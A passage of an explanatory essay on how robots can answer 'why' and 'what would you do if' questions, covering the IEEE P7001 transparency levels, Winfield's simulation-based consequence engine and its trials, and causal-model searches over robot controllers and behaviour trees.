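# Counterfactual explanations for robot behaviour and whether they require a model of the robot itself

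## What people ask robots, and what the answers are for

Autonomous robots sometimes surprise the people around them, so researchers in explainable robotics study how robots can explain their behaviour. A counterfactual explanation states how the situation would have had to differ for the robot to act differently, as in "I stopped because you were in the doorway, and had it been clear I would have driven through." A related kind of explanation answers a what-if question, which asks what the robot would do in a situation that has not occurred. Both concern behaviour that never took place, so a record of what the robot did is not enough to produce them. Researchers disagree about how a robot can produce true answers and whether it needs a model of itself to do so.

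The usual example, described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), is a vulnerable person who lives with a care robot and feels very unsure about it. It would help her to ask "why did you do that?", and it might help more to ask "what would you do if I fell down?" or what the robot would do if she forgot her medicine. From the replies she could build a mental model, a working understanding of the robot that she uses to predict what it will do. After a month she will know from watching the robot how it behaves at breakfast, but she may never have seen it deal with a fall, and she can hardly stage one to find out.

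People do ask robots questions of this sort. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a dataset of user questions, has categories for what the robot plans to do next, how it made a decision, and what could go wrong and how it would handle it. Another category covers the robot's mental states, with questions about what it believes cleaning a room includes or whether it found a task boring. The paper notes that it is controversial whether a robot should ascribe such states to itself in its answers. The controversy also affects what-if questions. On many accounts, a person who says what she would do in an emergency draws on a theory of mind, the capacity to explain and predict her own and others' actions. Many of those accounts hold that people do this by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions, but it does not follow that a robot has to answer in the same way.

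### The user levels of the IEEE standard

Winfield and his co-authors presented a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems for the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers). The working group, which Winfield chaired, distinguished five groups of people who need transparency: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. It wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for each group. The 2021 paper shortens the users' scale and words it only for robots. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) asked designers what they thought of the user levels, and their paper, *Mind The Gap*, reproduces a version for autonomous systems in general.

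| Level | For robots, abbreviated by Winfield and colleagues | For all autonomous systems, from Schor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A user manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
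| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the most recent activity |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of activity "in a given situation" |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The wording on the right comes from the August 2021 draft, but Schor and colleagues report that the published text contains no significant changes that mattered for their study. The standards board approved the text on 8 December 2021, and IEEE published it on 4 March 2022. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active and shows no current project for the working group, and IEEE's entry in the ANSI web store shows no amendments or corrections.

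So level 5, which the 2021 paper left blank, was later defined. Level 4 is ambiguous, because an explanation of activity "in a given situation" could, read literally, concern a situation that has already arisen. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises level 4 as the ability to answer hypothetical "what if?" questions. That agrees with the 2021 paper and is almost certainly what the working group meant.

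Each level for accident investigators includes the ones below it, but the user levels are not cumulative. A designer may supply the interactive visualisation in place of the manual, and a manufacturer could in principle fit a what-if function to a robot that has no why function and so cannot answer "why did you just do that?" In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered both functions beyond the robotics of the day, although they saw methods emerging. The standard, in the passage that Schor and colleagues quote, describes all the levels as technically feasible. These views are compatible, because a method may work in a laboratory long before anyone can build it into a product.

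The standard does not specify how to build any of these functions, and an assessor only has to determine whether the property is demonstrably there. The working group's definition of transparency calls for honest information, neither false nor deceptive, but the abbreviated levels include no measure of how often a robot's predictions of its own behaviour come true. Not every robot needs the function. Winfield and colleagues stop at level 2 for a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner, reasoning that it has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds.

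### Four questions about one cup of coffee

"Why?" and "what if?" cover several different requests, and an example from a program that fetches coffee helps to separate them. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses an agent with three ways of getting a cup. The kitchen has poor coffee for free but requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has decent coffee, also free, provided Ann is in. The shop has good coffee and charges for it. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the concepts in which programmers of such agents write their plans.) Suppose that the agent is an office robot and that this morning it took its own card, went to the kitchen and came back with coffee. Ann was out, a colleague's card was available, and the robot had money. Someone might now ask:

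- a plain why-question: "Why did you take your own card?"
- a contrastive why-question: "Why did you take your own card and not a colleague's?"
- a what-if question: "What would you do if Ann were in her office?"
- an outcome question: "What would happen if you went to the shop?"

Winikoff's method answers a plain why-question by starting from the action and moving up the tree of goals and plans above it. It collects the goals that the action served, the conditions that made it possible, the alternatives whose conditions failed, and the preferences that decided between the alternatives still open. The resulting explanation has six parts: the goal of getting kitchen coffee, the robot's own card, the availability of a staff card, Ann's absence, a preference for its own card over a colleague's, and a preference for the kitchen over the shop. To answer the contrastive why-question of why the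 robot took its own card rather than a colleague's, the method removes the parts that bear equally on both actions. This leaves only that the robot had its own card and that it prefers its own to a colleague's.

A counterfactual explanation usually answers a contrastive why-question. For example, "Had I not had my own card, I would have taken a colleague's" gives the fact that decided the choice. Winikoff nevertheless distinguishes contrastive questions, which are about something the agent did as compared with an alternative, from counterfactual questions, which are hypotheticals about something it did not do. Winikoff and colleagues list another variant, "how to be?", which is about what changes to the inputs would bring about a given outcome. A counterfactual explanation answers that question most literally, though puzzled people perhaps ask it aloud less often.

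Only the what-if question requires predicting the robot's own choice. The answer depends on the controller, the program or learned policy that turns the robot's inputs and internal state into actions. In this example, a good answer to the why-question does not contain that prediction. Its six parts include Ann's absence, which ruled out her office, and a ranking of the kitchen above the shop. They do not include a ranking of Ann's office against the kitchen, because the robot did not have to compare the two this morning. If Ann had been in, the robot might have gone to her office, or it might still have gone to the kitchen. Finding out requires applying the robot's way of choosing to a case it did not face.

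For the coffee robot, predicting a single decision may be enough. Predicting how a robot would respond to a person's fall is harder, because the robot's first move changes what its sensors pick up next, and a useful answer covers several steps ("I would come to you, speak to you, and call for help if you did not reply"). Such an answer needs a rollout, which is one simulated run of the controller from a given starting situation.

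The outcome question is about what happens in the world after a given action. A model of the shop, its prices and its coffee is enough to answer it, without a model of the controller. But if the shop is shut, the outcome depends on what the robot does next, so the outcome question becomes a what-if question.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts questions to robots by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. "What if I do X?" belongs to the doing rung, where the quantity is $P(y \mid do(x), z)$, the probability of outcome $y$ if the agent sets $X$ to $x$, given that it observes $z$. "Why did I do this instead of that?" and "what if the state were different?" belong to the imagining rung, where the quantity is $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would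 have occurred under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually occurred.

The question about the fall belongs with doing, because nobody has fallen and there is no actual outcome to take into account. It fits the scheme a little awkwardly, because the robot's action takes the place of the outcome and we set the situation instead. The quantity is therefore $P(a \mid do(s), z)$, where $s$ is the fall and $a$ is the robot's response. "What would you have done this morning if Ann had been in?" belongs with imagining. If the controller has no randomness and the log is complete, the difference hardly matters in practice, because one can restore this morning's state, put Ann in her office, and run the controller. If the controller makes random choices or the log omits part of its internal state, someone must also work out which random choices or missing values are compatible with what the robot did.

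### From the answer to the person's prediction

A what-if function is meant to help a person through a chain of steps. The robot's answer to her question improves her mental model of the robot, which lets her predict its behaviour in cases she never asked about. Her trust then becomes calibrated, so that she relies on the robot where it is reliable and stays cautious where it is not. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) describes the middle of this chain when it almost defines transparency as what lets users form a more accurate mental model. Any step can fail, and the person may not notice if an early one does.

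A person who asks a robot what it would do "if I fell down" hasn't said where she falls, whether she can speak, or whether the robot is in the next room or on its charger. These details have to be filled in before any controller can respond, and the answer holds for the resulting case, which may not be the one she had in mind.

The answer can also lack fidelity, meaning that it doesn't match what the robot computes or does. Winikoff and colleagues consider an invented explanation potentially worse than none, because it can mislead. They distinguish between explanations that come directly from the decision-making module or a log of its decisions and those that come from a substitute model, which may diverge from the original. Their examples show that fluency and fidelity are only loosely connected. When they asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a city visit, it gave many types of explanation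 but no information on whether any of them reflected the actual reasons. A service robot with a conventional planner kept a log containing trustworthy reasons, but developers had to extract them by hand.

A log can't answer questions about the fall, because the fall has not happened. Answering them requires running the controller itself, or a substitute for it, on an imagined case. Winikoff and colleagues similarly recommend checking ordinary why-explanations by running the system on hypothetical scenarios to see whether changing the alleged reason changes the behaviour. A robot that answers what-if questions well would therefore also have a way to test its answers to "why?"

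Even if a robot's answer is true, its owner still has to draw the right lesson from it. A reply explains one fall, but she may assume it also applies to a fall in the garden, or on a night when the robot is charging. Winikoff and colleagues therefore include in their scoresheet whether an explanation indicates which cases it covers. Another remedy is to let people ask again. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposes a tool for a system that predicts medical risk. Users change a patient's features and watch the prediction change, so that they build up their mental model deliberately. A robot's owner could vary the details of the fall in the same way, if the robot answered quickly enough to hold her interest.

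A forward-prediction test, in which a person predicts what the system will do in a new case, can check whether the owner has learned anything. *Transparency* (2017) mentions asking people to estimate a system's output for given inputs. A recent version appears in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), where the instructions use "robot" to mean a language model that answers yes-or-no questions. The guesser, also a language model in this step, reads a question and the robot's answer, writes a follow-up question whose answer it can confidently guess, and records the guess. A drawback for care robots is that this procedure favours cases in which the guesser already feels sure, whereas the owner most needs to know about the cases that would surprise her.

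Good predictions may still not produce calibrated trust. Winfield and colleagues cite evidence that explanation mechanisms made people over-confident in a model, and Winikoff, in an evaluation with human subjects, found no clear benefit from giving explanations. Both findings concern explanations in general or answers to "why?", so they do not establish the effect of what-if answers, but they are reason enough not to assume that good predictions lead to calibrated trust. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* reserves its highest level of transparency measurement for systems tested with end users, which is stricter than the IEEE assessor's check that a function is present.

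Winfield proposes that a robot answer what-if questions by running an internal simulation of itself, its surroundings and the other agents in them. Critics object that this can work only in small domains, and that a robot needs a theory of mind to forecast its own actions. An alternative is to give the imagined case directly to the robot's controller, which makes it doubtful that the robot needs a self-model (something inside it that predicts its own behaviour) beyond the controller it already has.

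## The case for a simulation of the robot inside the robot

Engineers commonly test a new control program in a simulator before running it on a real robot. The simulator models the robot's body, its sensors and the physics of its surroundings. The roboticist Alan Winfield proposes putting such a simulator inside the robot and continually resetting it to match the robot's current surroundings. The robot could then try an action in simulation before taking it. In *Robots with Internal Models* (2014), Winfield argued for this mainly on grounds of safety. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), he added that a robot could describe its simulations in words, and so tell its owner what it would do if she fell down.

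The proposal's main attraction is that the simulated robot runs the same controller as the real one. A manual can go out of date, and a separate model trained to imitate the robot may diverge from it. A copy of the controller, given the same inputs and internal state, produces the same action, or the same range of actions if the controller makes random choices. Any errors must then come from the rest of the simulation, such as its sensors, physics and people. The simulator can also follow a chain of events. When the simulated robot moves towards a fallen person, the simulator computes what the robot's sensors would detect next, and the copied controller responds. This works even if the real robot has never encountered a fall. A robot that moves among people can also use the simulator all day to avoid hitting them, so explanations need not be the only reason to build it.

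Winfield has a further reason for wanting this in care robots. The makers of such a robot will probably give it some model of the elderly person it looks after, but that person starts with no model of the robot or, worse, a mistaken one. Spoken predictions would reduce that imbalance. In Scientific American's *How to Make a Robot Use Theory of Mind*, Henny Admoni of Carnegie Mellon University, who took no part in the research, saw a similar benefit in the ability of a system like Winfield's to explain why it did something.

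### The consequence engine

Winfield's name for the machinery is the "consequence engine". It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats the following cycle:

1. An object tracker locates the robot and the things around it, and measures the speed and direction of anything that moves.
2. The engine uses these data to set up a world model, which contains the walls, hazards and other agents, and places a model of the robot in it.
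3. The real controller generates the possible next actions and passes them to its copy inside the simulator.
4. The simulator runs the first action for a set time and records where everyone ends up and whether anything collided. It then returns to the same starting state and runs the next action, until it has tried them all.
5. An evaluator applies rules to the results, for example that every collision is unsafe.
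6. The evaluator sends its recommendations to the real controller, which selects an action and carries it out.

The robot can work without the engine, which only restricts or adjusts what the controller would otherwise do. *Experiments in artificial culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) gives typical settings, in which the engine simulates each of 30 actions for 10 seconds and repeats the cycle every half second.

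In a 2014 chapter, Winfield works through a small example in which a robot approaches a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead. The robot has four possible actions.

| Candidate action | Movement in the simulation | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 5 cm | Robot hits the wall |
| Ahead | 10 cm | Robot falls into the hole |
| Ahead right | 20 cm | Robot is safe |
| Stand still | 0 cm | Robot is safe |

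The evaluator rates both moving ahead right and standing still as safe. The controller then picks ahead right, because that almost certainly brings the robot closer to its destination. The engine has therefore predicted the outcomes of four actions, but not which one the robot would take. The controller decides that afterwards, using a preference that is not in the table.

Winfield argues that adding the engine can't make a robot less safe. Wrongly rejecting a safe action only makes the robot too cautious, and wrongly passing an unsafe one leaves it no less safe than it would be without the engine. Even if this argument holds for safety, it does not carry over to explanation, because an owner may rely on a false prediction and end up worse off than if the robot had said nothing.

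### Simulating everyone else

The world model needs a way to move the other agents. The simpler option is a rule, such as "this person will keep walking in the same direction at the same speed unless something blocks them." Roboticists call this a ballistic model. The alternative is to treat the other agent as a copy of the robot and run the engine from that agent's position. Winfield links the two options to rival accounts of how people understand one another, one holding that they apply a theory of how minds work and the other that they simulate other minds.

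Of the experiments Winfield describes as carried out, only one used copies. In it, Vanderelst and Winfield had one robot imitate another after watching it travel to a goal. When the demonstrator took a detour even though the direct path was clear, the observer inferred that the detour was part of the goal and included it. When an obstacle had forced the detour, the observer went straight to the goal. It told the cases apart by simulating what it would have had to do itself to reach each possible goal.

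Using itself as the model works well when a robot is predicting another robot of the same type. But a care robot that used itself as the model of an elderly woman who has fallen would learn little about whether she can get up or speak. For the question about the fall, the robot probably needs rules about people, even if it needs no rules about itself.

### Answering "what would you do if I fell down?"

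Winfield arrived at question answering through a proposal about robots that tell each other stories. An ordinary robot with a consequence engine discards the actions it decides against. Winfield suggests it could describe them aloud instead, as in "if I had turned left I would have collided with a wall." A second robot of the same type would hear the sentence, convert it back into an action sequence, and run that sequence, rather than one it had generated itself, in its own simulator.

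A sentence like this already answers the contrastive question "why did you go right and not left?", and the engine produces the material for it during normal operation. To answer "why did you just do that?", the robot would also need a memory of its recent actions, so that it could re-run the last sequence and describe it. Winfield's example of a reply is "I turned left because I didn't want to bump into you."

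In Winfield's account, the robot answers the question about the fall by interpreting the words, setting its internal model to match the situation they describe, running the model, and narrating the actions it predicts it would take.

In normal operation the object tracker supplies the starting situation, but here the speaker's words have to supply it. "I" refers to the model of the speaker, and "fell down" has to become a change in that model, so that she is lying on the floor and not moving. The robot can take most of what she left out from its current world model, which already contains the furniture, her last position and its own. This gives it a situation to start from, though it may guess the wrong room. The storytelling proposal avoids the difficulty of interpretation by assuming that both robots use each word for the same part of an action sequence, but a robot and its owner have no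 such agreement.

The engine's usual cycle takes an action as given, but the owner wants to know which action the robot would choose, so the model has to be run differently. With only the usual cycle, the robot could tell her what would happen if it came to her, stayed where it was, or called for help. It would still have to apply its own way of choosing among these actions, move the simulation forward under the chosen one, and choose again in the new situation. The resulting series of choices is the rollout she is asking for.

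A faithful rollout of the robot's behaviour in an imagined scene needs a simulated consequence engine as well as a copy of the controller. The real robot acts on both together, and the engine matters most when someone is in danger. Running the copied controller alone would predict how the robot would behave without its engine. The simulated engine works from the simulated scene and, like the real one, tests fixed actions on a plain copy of the controller. It contains no further engine, so there is no infinite regress. The rollout need not be slow, at least in a small domain. If a cycle takes half a second, predicting ten seconds of behaviour takes twenty cycles, or about ten seconds of computing.

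Winfield's four steps do not cover any of this, but they do not rule it out. Winfield also cites a related approach by Kennedy and colleagues (2009), in which a robot reasons about another agent by supposing that the agent has one of the robot's own strategies. Kennedy and colleagues point out that a robot could use hypothetical situations in the same way to predict its own actions.

The narration may need more than one rollout. "I would come to you, speak to you, and call for help if you did not reply" describes two possible futures, one in which the person replies and one in which she doesn't. A single run of the simulator produces only one of them. The robot would have to detect that its behaviour depends on whether she replies, simulate both cases, and combine them into a sentence she can follow.

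### The corridor trial

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested the engine in a model corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. A small wheeled robot had to travel the length of the corridor past five robots of the same type, which stood in for people absorbed in their phones. The five drove straight ahead at fixed speeds and turned away from anything their short-range infrared sensors detected. The engine received new positions and repeated its simulations every half second. It counted an action as dangerous if the simulated run brought another robot within 22 centimetres of the first.

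Each candidate action $a$ was a point to drive towards, with a base value $s(a)$ that rose towards the far end of the corridor and fell slightly away from the centre line. The engine subtracted a large penalty from the dangerous ones. With the penalty that Blum and colleagues call typical, the result is

$$V(a) = s(a) - 100\,d(a)\,\max_{a'} s(a'),$$

where $d(a)$ is 1 if the simulation found danger and 0 if it did not. The robot took the action with the highest $V$.

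For comparison, the same robot made the trip without the engine, driving straight for the far end and using only its infrared sensors to avoid collisions. The team reports 54 runs with real robots and 88 in simulation. In *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), a Robohub post about the paper, Winfield says that the engine cut the average share of time that another robot was too close from about 20 per cent to zero. The paper makes the slightly weaker claim that the robot was almost perfectly safe in simulation and that the improvement with real robots was large. The engine ran an average of between 8 and 10 simulations per time step, because it ignored robots and destinations outside a limited area of attention. With the engine, the robot took about 50 per cent longer to arrive and travelled about 30 per cent further.

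These results show that the simulations were accurate enough to steer by, but they are weaker evidence that the robot could have told someone in advance what it was going to do. Each simulation held the robot to a single action for between 7.5 and 15 seconds, while the real robot could change its action every half second. The robot therefore often didn't follow the path that the engine had simulated for the chosen action. Steering didn't require the two paths to match, because the engine replaced its predictions at every cycle, which also kept errors from building up. But a person who asks about a fall hears the prediction once and may rely on it weeks later.

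The 88 simulated runs come closer to a test of self-prediction, although Blum and colleagues did not intend them as one. In the runs that used the engine, a simulated robot carried a simulated engine and made its own choices all the way down the corridor, which is the full rollout needed for a what-if answer. The simulated and real robots had very similar results for time taken, distance, danger and number of simulations, but with the engine in use all four differences were statistically significant. The comparison concerns averages, so it doesn't establish whether the simulation would have predicted the path of a particular robot on a particular run.

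Two differences between the simulated and real robots would matter to an owner. The simulated robot was safer than the real one, because its internal predictions came from the same simulator that then moved it. Answers based on such a simulation would therefore tend to overstate the real robot's safety. In 10 to 20 per cent of the pure simulations, a robot also got stuck, usually against a wall, which did not happen with the real robots. The team removed those runs from the statistics. A robot answering a question would have no one to remove them, so it might wrongly tell its owner that it would get stuck on the way to help her.

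Conditions in the trial were also easier than in a home. Overhead motion-capture cameras gave the robot the exact position of everything that moved, a laptop ran the engine, and the simulator had a copy of the controller that the five other robots were using.

Suppose someone asked this robot what it would do if she fell down in its corridor. Its world model could represent her as a stationary obstacle, and its only actions are to drive to various points. The correct answer would be something like "I would go round you, keep 22 centimetres away if I could, and carry on to the far end." This answer would be alarming but useful, because she would learn that the robot is no help in a fall. The robot could produce it without any concept of injury. A care robot would need actions such as calling for help, and an evaluator that took account of what happens to the person, before its simulation could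 predict a better response.

### Two pedestrians and an indecisive rescuer

In the corridor only one robot had an engine. Winfield also describes a trial in which two robots with engines approached each other, each using the simple rule that the other would keep going straight. In four of the five runs they passed without trouble, usually because one turned first. In the fifth, both turned at the same moment into each other's path and briefly dodged from side to side, as people do on pavements, before getting past.

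Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but each robot had a good model of its own body and controller and still did something its simulation had not included, because it had to respond to a move it had not predicted. Even a robot that can simulate itself perfectly will mispredict its own behaviour if it mispredicts the people it is responding to, and in a fall a great deal depends on the other person.

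In the third set of trials, the engine had a rule about other people's safety. If all the robot's actions leave the human equally safe, the evaluator recommends those that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it recommends those least dangerous for the human, even at some risk to the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield tested this on small humanoid NAO robots, with one playing a person walking towards danger. The robot with the engine reliably left its own route to intercept the other, which stopped to avoid a collision. In some versions, the rescuer first called out "danger!" If the other robot replied that it had understood, the rescuer reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on. Because the rescuer's behaviour depended on the reply, a robot that had to predict that behaviour would need to simulate what happens with and without the reply.

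Then the experimenters had two robots walk towards danger at once. The rescuer started midway between them and had no rule about which to save first. In three of the five trials, it set off towards one and then switched to the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributes the switching partly to the engine re-evaluating everything, perhaps once a second. Earlier trials with wheeled robots had produced the same behaviour.

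If the rescuer had announced its choice after the first cycle, the announcement would have accurately reported the engine's recommendation at that moment, but in those three trials it would have wrongly predicted what the robot went on to do. A full rollout, with the engine running again at every step, could at least have shown that the robot was liable to switch. It might not have shown which of the two the robot would end up helping, because in such a balanced case small differences in position can change the choice. The best available answer may then be "I might start towards one of you and change course", which a designer would want to know before the robot left the laboratory.

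### From thought experiment to working robot

The robots in these trials did not answer any questions. In 2018 Winfield presented the storytelling robots and the care robot that explains itself as a thought experiment. *When robots tell each other stories*, an essay on the same idea, also presents the model as hypothetical, introducing its possible uses with Winfield's words "If it could be built". Scientific American reported that his next step was to have one robot describe its intended or past actions aloud and a second robot interpret the description by simulating it.

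Two years later, in the abstract of a talk, Winfield (2020) described current work within RoboTIPS to apply artificial theory of mind to robots that explain themselves, and gave "what would you do if I fell down?" as an example question. RoboTIPS ran from March 2019 to February 2024 under a British research fellowship awarded to Marina Jirotka. According to UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*, its central product was to be the Ethical Black Box, which records data about a robot's actions so that people can work out what happened after an incident. The project's own list of papers, *publications and useful links*, extends to 2025. Its titles cover data recorders, accident investigation, ethical risk assessment and explanations for self-driving cars, but none mentions a robot answering what-if questions.

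Of these papers, *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering* (Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a robot that answers questions. It describes a system that would let an investigator question a factory robot after an accident. The system would match each question to entries in a store of facts drawn from the robot's knowledge and its black box, then pass the relevant ones to a language model that writes the reply. In the paper's imagined dialogue, the investigator asks what the robot was doing on Monday morning, whether it saw anyone in the workspace, and whether it noticed unusual forces on its arm. These questions are all about the past, so recorded data is enough to answer them. The paper reports no test of the system and lists the faithfulness of the answers as an open problem.

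Work on the storytelling robots also progressed slowly. Winfield and Blackmore described the experiments as "in preparation" in 2021, and Winfield's 2024 abstract for *Towards robots with common sense* still refers to robots that tell each other stories as "current work". The safety and ethics trials therefore remain the main experimental support for the proposal, but nobody in those trials asked a robot about a hypothetical case and compared its answer with what it then did.

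*Introducing RISK* (Wallbridge and Zhang, 2022), by a separate group, takes up the idea of showing people the simulations themselves. In its system, Rapid Internal Simulation of Knowledge, the robot simulates a hypothetical situation while it works and records the simulation so that people without technical training can watch it later. After an accident, they could compare the recording with what happened. A mismatch might show that the robot had misperceived an object or that the simulation was faulty.

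In one example, a person sits writing at a table with a drink can near one arm. The robot simulates whether the arm could knock the can over and uses the result to decide whether to act. The developers can make the accident possible or impossible in the simulation by moving the can or changing the model of the person. These hypothetical changes are to the person and the can, so the simulation directly answers a question about the outcome, namely whether the arm would knock the can over. To show someone what the robot would do, the recording would have to continue through the robot's decision and its movement towards the can.

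Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson found in *Improving Robot Transparency* that a live display of a robot's decision-making helped observers understand it, so Wallbridge and Zhang had reason to hope that their recording would help viewers too. But the live display showed decisions the robot was actually making, and a recording of something that never happened may be harder to interpret. Wallbridge and Zhang also built their example in Gazebo, a standard robot simulator, so the robot running the simulations was itself simulated, and they acknowledge that this makes the example's validity questionable. They had yet to run a user study, use a real robot or add spoken explanations.

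## The case for questioning the controller directly

One can find out what a robot would do in a situation $S$ by working out the inputs and internal state that $S$ would produce, giving them to the robot's controller, and reading off the action. If the controller is a function $\pi$, the action is $\pi(S)$. This method requires no separate model of how the robot behaves, and for a single decision it does not require simulating the robot's body or surroundings either.

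The advantage of questioning the controller directly is that the mechanism that produces the answer is the one that will act if $S$ ever happens. Winfield's copied controller has the same advantage, but its answer also depends on the rest of the simulation.

Querying the controller directly still takes some engineering. The program must separate choosing an action from carrying it out, so that a query does not start the motors. If the controller has a memory, the program should query a copy or restore the memory afterwards, so that an imagined event, such as a fall, does not stay in it. If the controller makes random choices, the program needs to run the query many times and report the range of actions with their frequencies.

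### What a greeting robot would do if someone looked away

Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, describe a robot simple enough to question with pencil and paper. They stood it in the entrance hall of a university building, where it tried to get people to talk to it. Software estimates the pose of each visible person from a depth camera and attaches a confidence value to the estimate. It also computes an engagement value from the person's distance and from how directly the person and the robot face each other. The robot then gives each person $X$ a score:

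$$\text{Score}(X) = \text{pose confidence}_X \times \text{engagement}_X$$

If the highest-scoring person is above a threshold, the robot looks at them with a happy expression, waves and says something like "Hi". If nobody scores highly enough, it looks straight ahead and greets no one in particular. If it sees nobody, it does nothing.

*Towards Explainable Proactive Robot Interactions for Groups of People in Unstructured Environments* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2024) gives formulas for engagement in an earlier version of the system. A person whose body is turned $\theta$ degrees away from the robot has a gaze value of $\max(0, 1 - \theta/180)$. Multiplying this by the robot's gaze value towards the person gives the mutual gaze $M$. Engagement is $\min(1, M/d)$, where $d$ is the distance between them.

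The following numbers are invented. Two people, A and B, are in the hall, the threshold is 0.2, and for simplicity the robot counts as facing both of them.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 m | 2.5 m |
| Turned away by | 0° | 45° |
| Mutual gaze | 1 | 0.75 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pose confidence | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Score | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The robot greets A. Someone asks, "What would you do if A looked away?" The controller cannot take "looked away" as an input, so the phrase has to be converted to an angle. Suppose A turns 90 degrees to the side. Her mutual gaze falls to 0.5, her engagement to 0.25 and her score to 0.225. B, at 0.24, now has the highest score and is above the threshold, so the answer is "I would greet B."

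The same rule gives the angle at which the decision flips. A's score is $0.9 \times M/2$, which equals B's 0.24 when $M$ is about 0.53, the value at which she has turned 84 degrees. The robot could therefore explain its actual greeting by saying "I greeted A because she was facing me, and if she had turned more than 84 degrees away I would have greeted B." A program could find that angle by calling the rule repeatedly, whereas the what-if question needed only one call.

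The number 84 depends on B. If B left the hall, A could turn as far as 100 degrees before her score dropped to the threshold, and beyond that the robot would give its general greeting. An owner who remembered the robot's true answer only as "it ignores people who turn away" would therefore be slightly wrong about how it behaves.

A more serious difficulty is that changing one input may change others. Suppose A turns by 80 degrees. If her pose confidence stays at 0.9, she scores 0.25 and the robot still greets her. But a pose estimator may give a lower confidence for a body viewed from the side. If the confidence fell to 0.8, A would score 0.22 and the robot would greet B. In that case, the controller's first output would be correct for the inputs it was given, but those inputs would not match the scene. Love and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 model leaves out the relations between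 the confidence values and everything else.

A full description of $S$ also has to include the robot's internal state, meaning what it is doing and what it has just seen. The 2024 version waits whenever an earlier action is still running, so if the robot is halfway through a wave, the correct answer to the question about A is that it would finish waving. That version also averages engagement over a short period before sorting people into engagement levels, so a glance at the door has little effect.

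### Searching a causal model for the reason

Love and colleagues use a causal model, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, to automate the search for a change that would flip the robot's decision. For each person, arrows run from distance and mutual gaze to engagement, and from engagement and pose confidence to the decision. The graph grows when people arrive and shrinks when they leave.

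Each intervention in the search sets one variable to a new value, recalculates the variables that depend on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. Moving A from 2 metres to 4 halves her engagement, because engagement depends on distance, but setting her engagement to 0.25 directly does not move her. A method that changed each input independently could put A 4 metres away and keep her engagement at 0.5, a combination that the formula rules out.

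For each variable, the program looks for a threshold beyond which every value changes the decision. The 2024 paper calls such a variable a critical influence. A variable with unordered values qualifies only if every alternative value changes the decision. The person asking can narrow down what counts as a different decision by naming another action, another target or both. Love and colleagues compute the decision after each intervention by calling the robot's own decision module again, since it is only a short list of rules.

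They tested this with a camera at the end of an office hallway instead of a robot. The system had decided to greet a person, C. When asked only why, it gave eleven reasons, each sufficient by itself. One was that C was more than 1.25 metres away, because if C had been closer, the system would have treated C as already interacting with it and tried to keep the interaction going. When asked why it had not picked A, it gave two reasons: A was not in a group with the robot, and A's engagement was low. Changing either would have made A the target of an action other than greeting. When asked why it had not *greeted* A, it found no single change that would have been enough. One pair of changes that would have worked was A looking at the camera and a more confident pose estimate.

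The method therefore answers plain and contrastive why-questions with counterfactual explanations. The robot in the entrance hall could also add a sentence about what it would have done had the stated reason been false, which answers a what-if question about a moment that has just passed. The team also tested whether such sentences helped the people who read them. People have to write the causal graph and the wording for each variable, but they already have the decision rule.

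The program's decisions match the controller's exactly as long as it calls the real rule. The thresholds it reports may not match, because the search tries only a limited set of values for each variable. In the hallway example, every reported threshold is a multiple of 0.25. With steps that coarse, the search could show only that A loses the greeting somewhere between a mutual gaze of 0.75 and one of 0.5. If the robot then said it had chosen A "because her mutual gaze was at least 0.75", a listener would wrongly infer that it would have chosen B at 0.6.

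### Behaviour trees

Writing the graph by hand is practical for a robot with one rule. Many robots run on a behaviour tree instead, and much of their graph can be derived from the program.

Suppose a care robot has a small tree whose root has two branches. The left branch checks whether someone is on the floor and, if so, runs a node called "respond", which chooses between speaking to the person and calling for help. The right branch does the tidying. Several times a second, a signal called a tick enters at the root and passes through the tree from left to right. The root is a *fallback*, which runs its children in order until one succeeds. The left branch is a *sequence*, which runs its children in order until one fails. Both also stop at a child that is still busy. At the moment nobody is on the floor, so the check fails, the left branch fails with it, and the robot tidies.

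Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, automatically turn a behaviour tree into a causal model. Each node $i$ gets a variable $E_i$ for whether it ran and $r_i$ for what it returned, and a node that acts also gets $d_i$ for the action it chose. The tree's layout determines the causal arrows. The leftmost child runs if its parent runs. Any later child of a sequence runs only if the sibling to its left succeeded, and any later child of a fallback runs only if that sibling failed. One node may change a variable that a later node reads, so the model keeps a separate copy of each such variable for each stage of the tick. Without the copies, a node that both read and changed a variable would be a cause of its own input.

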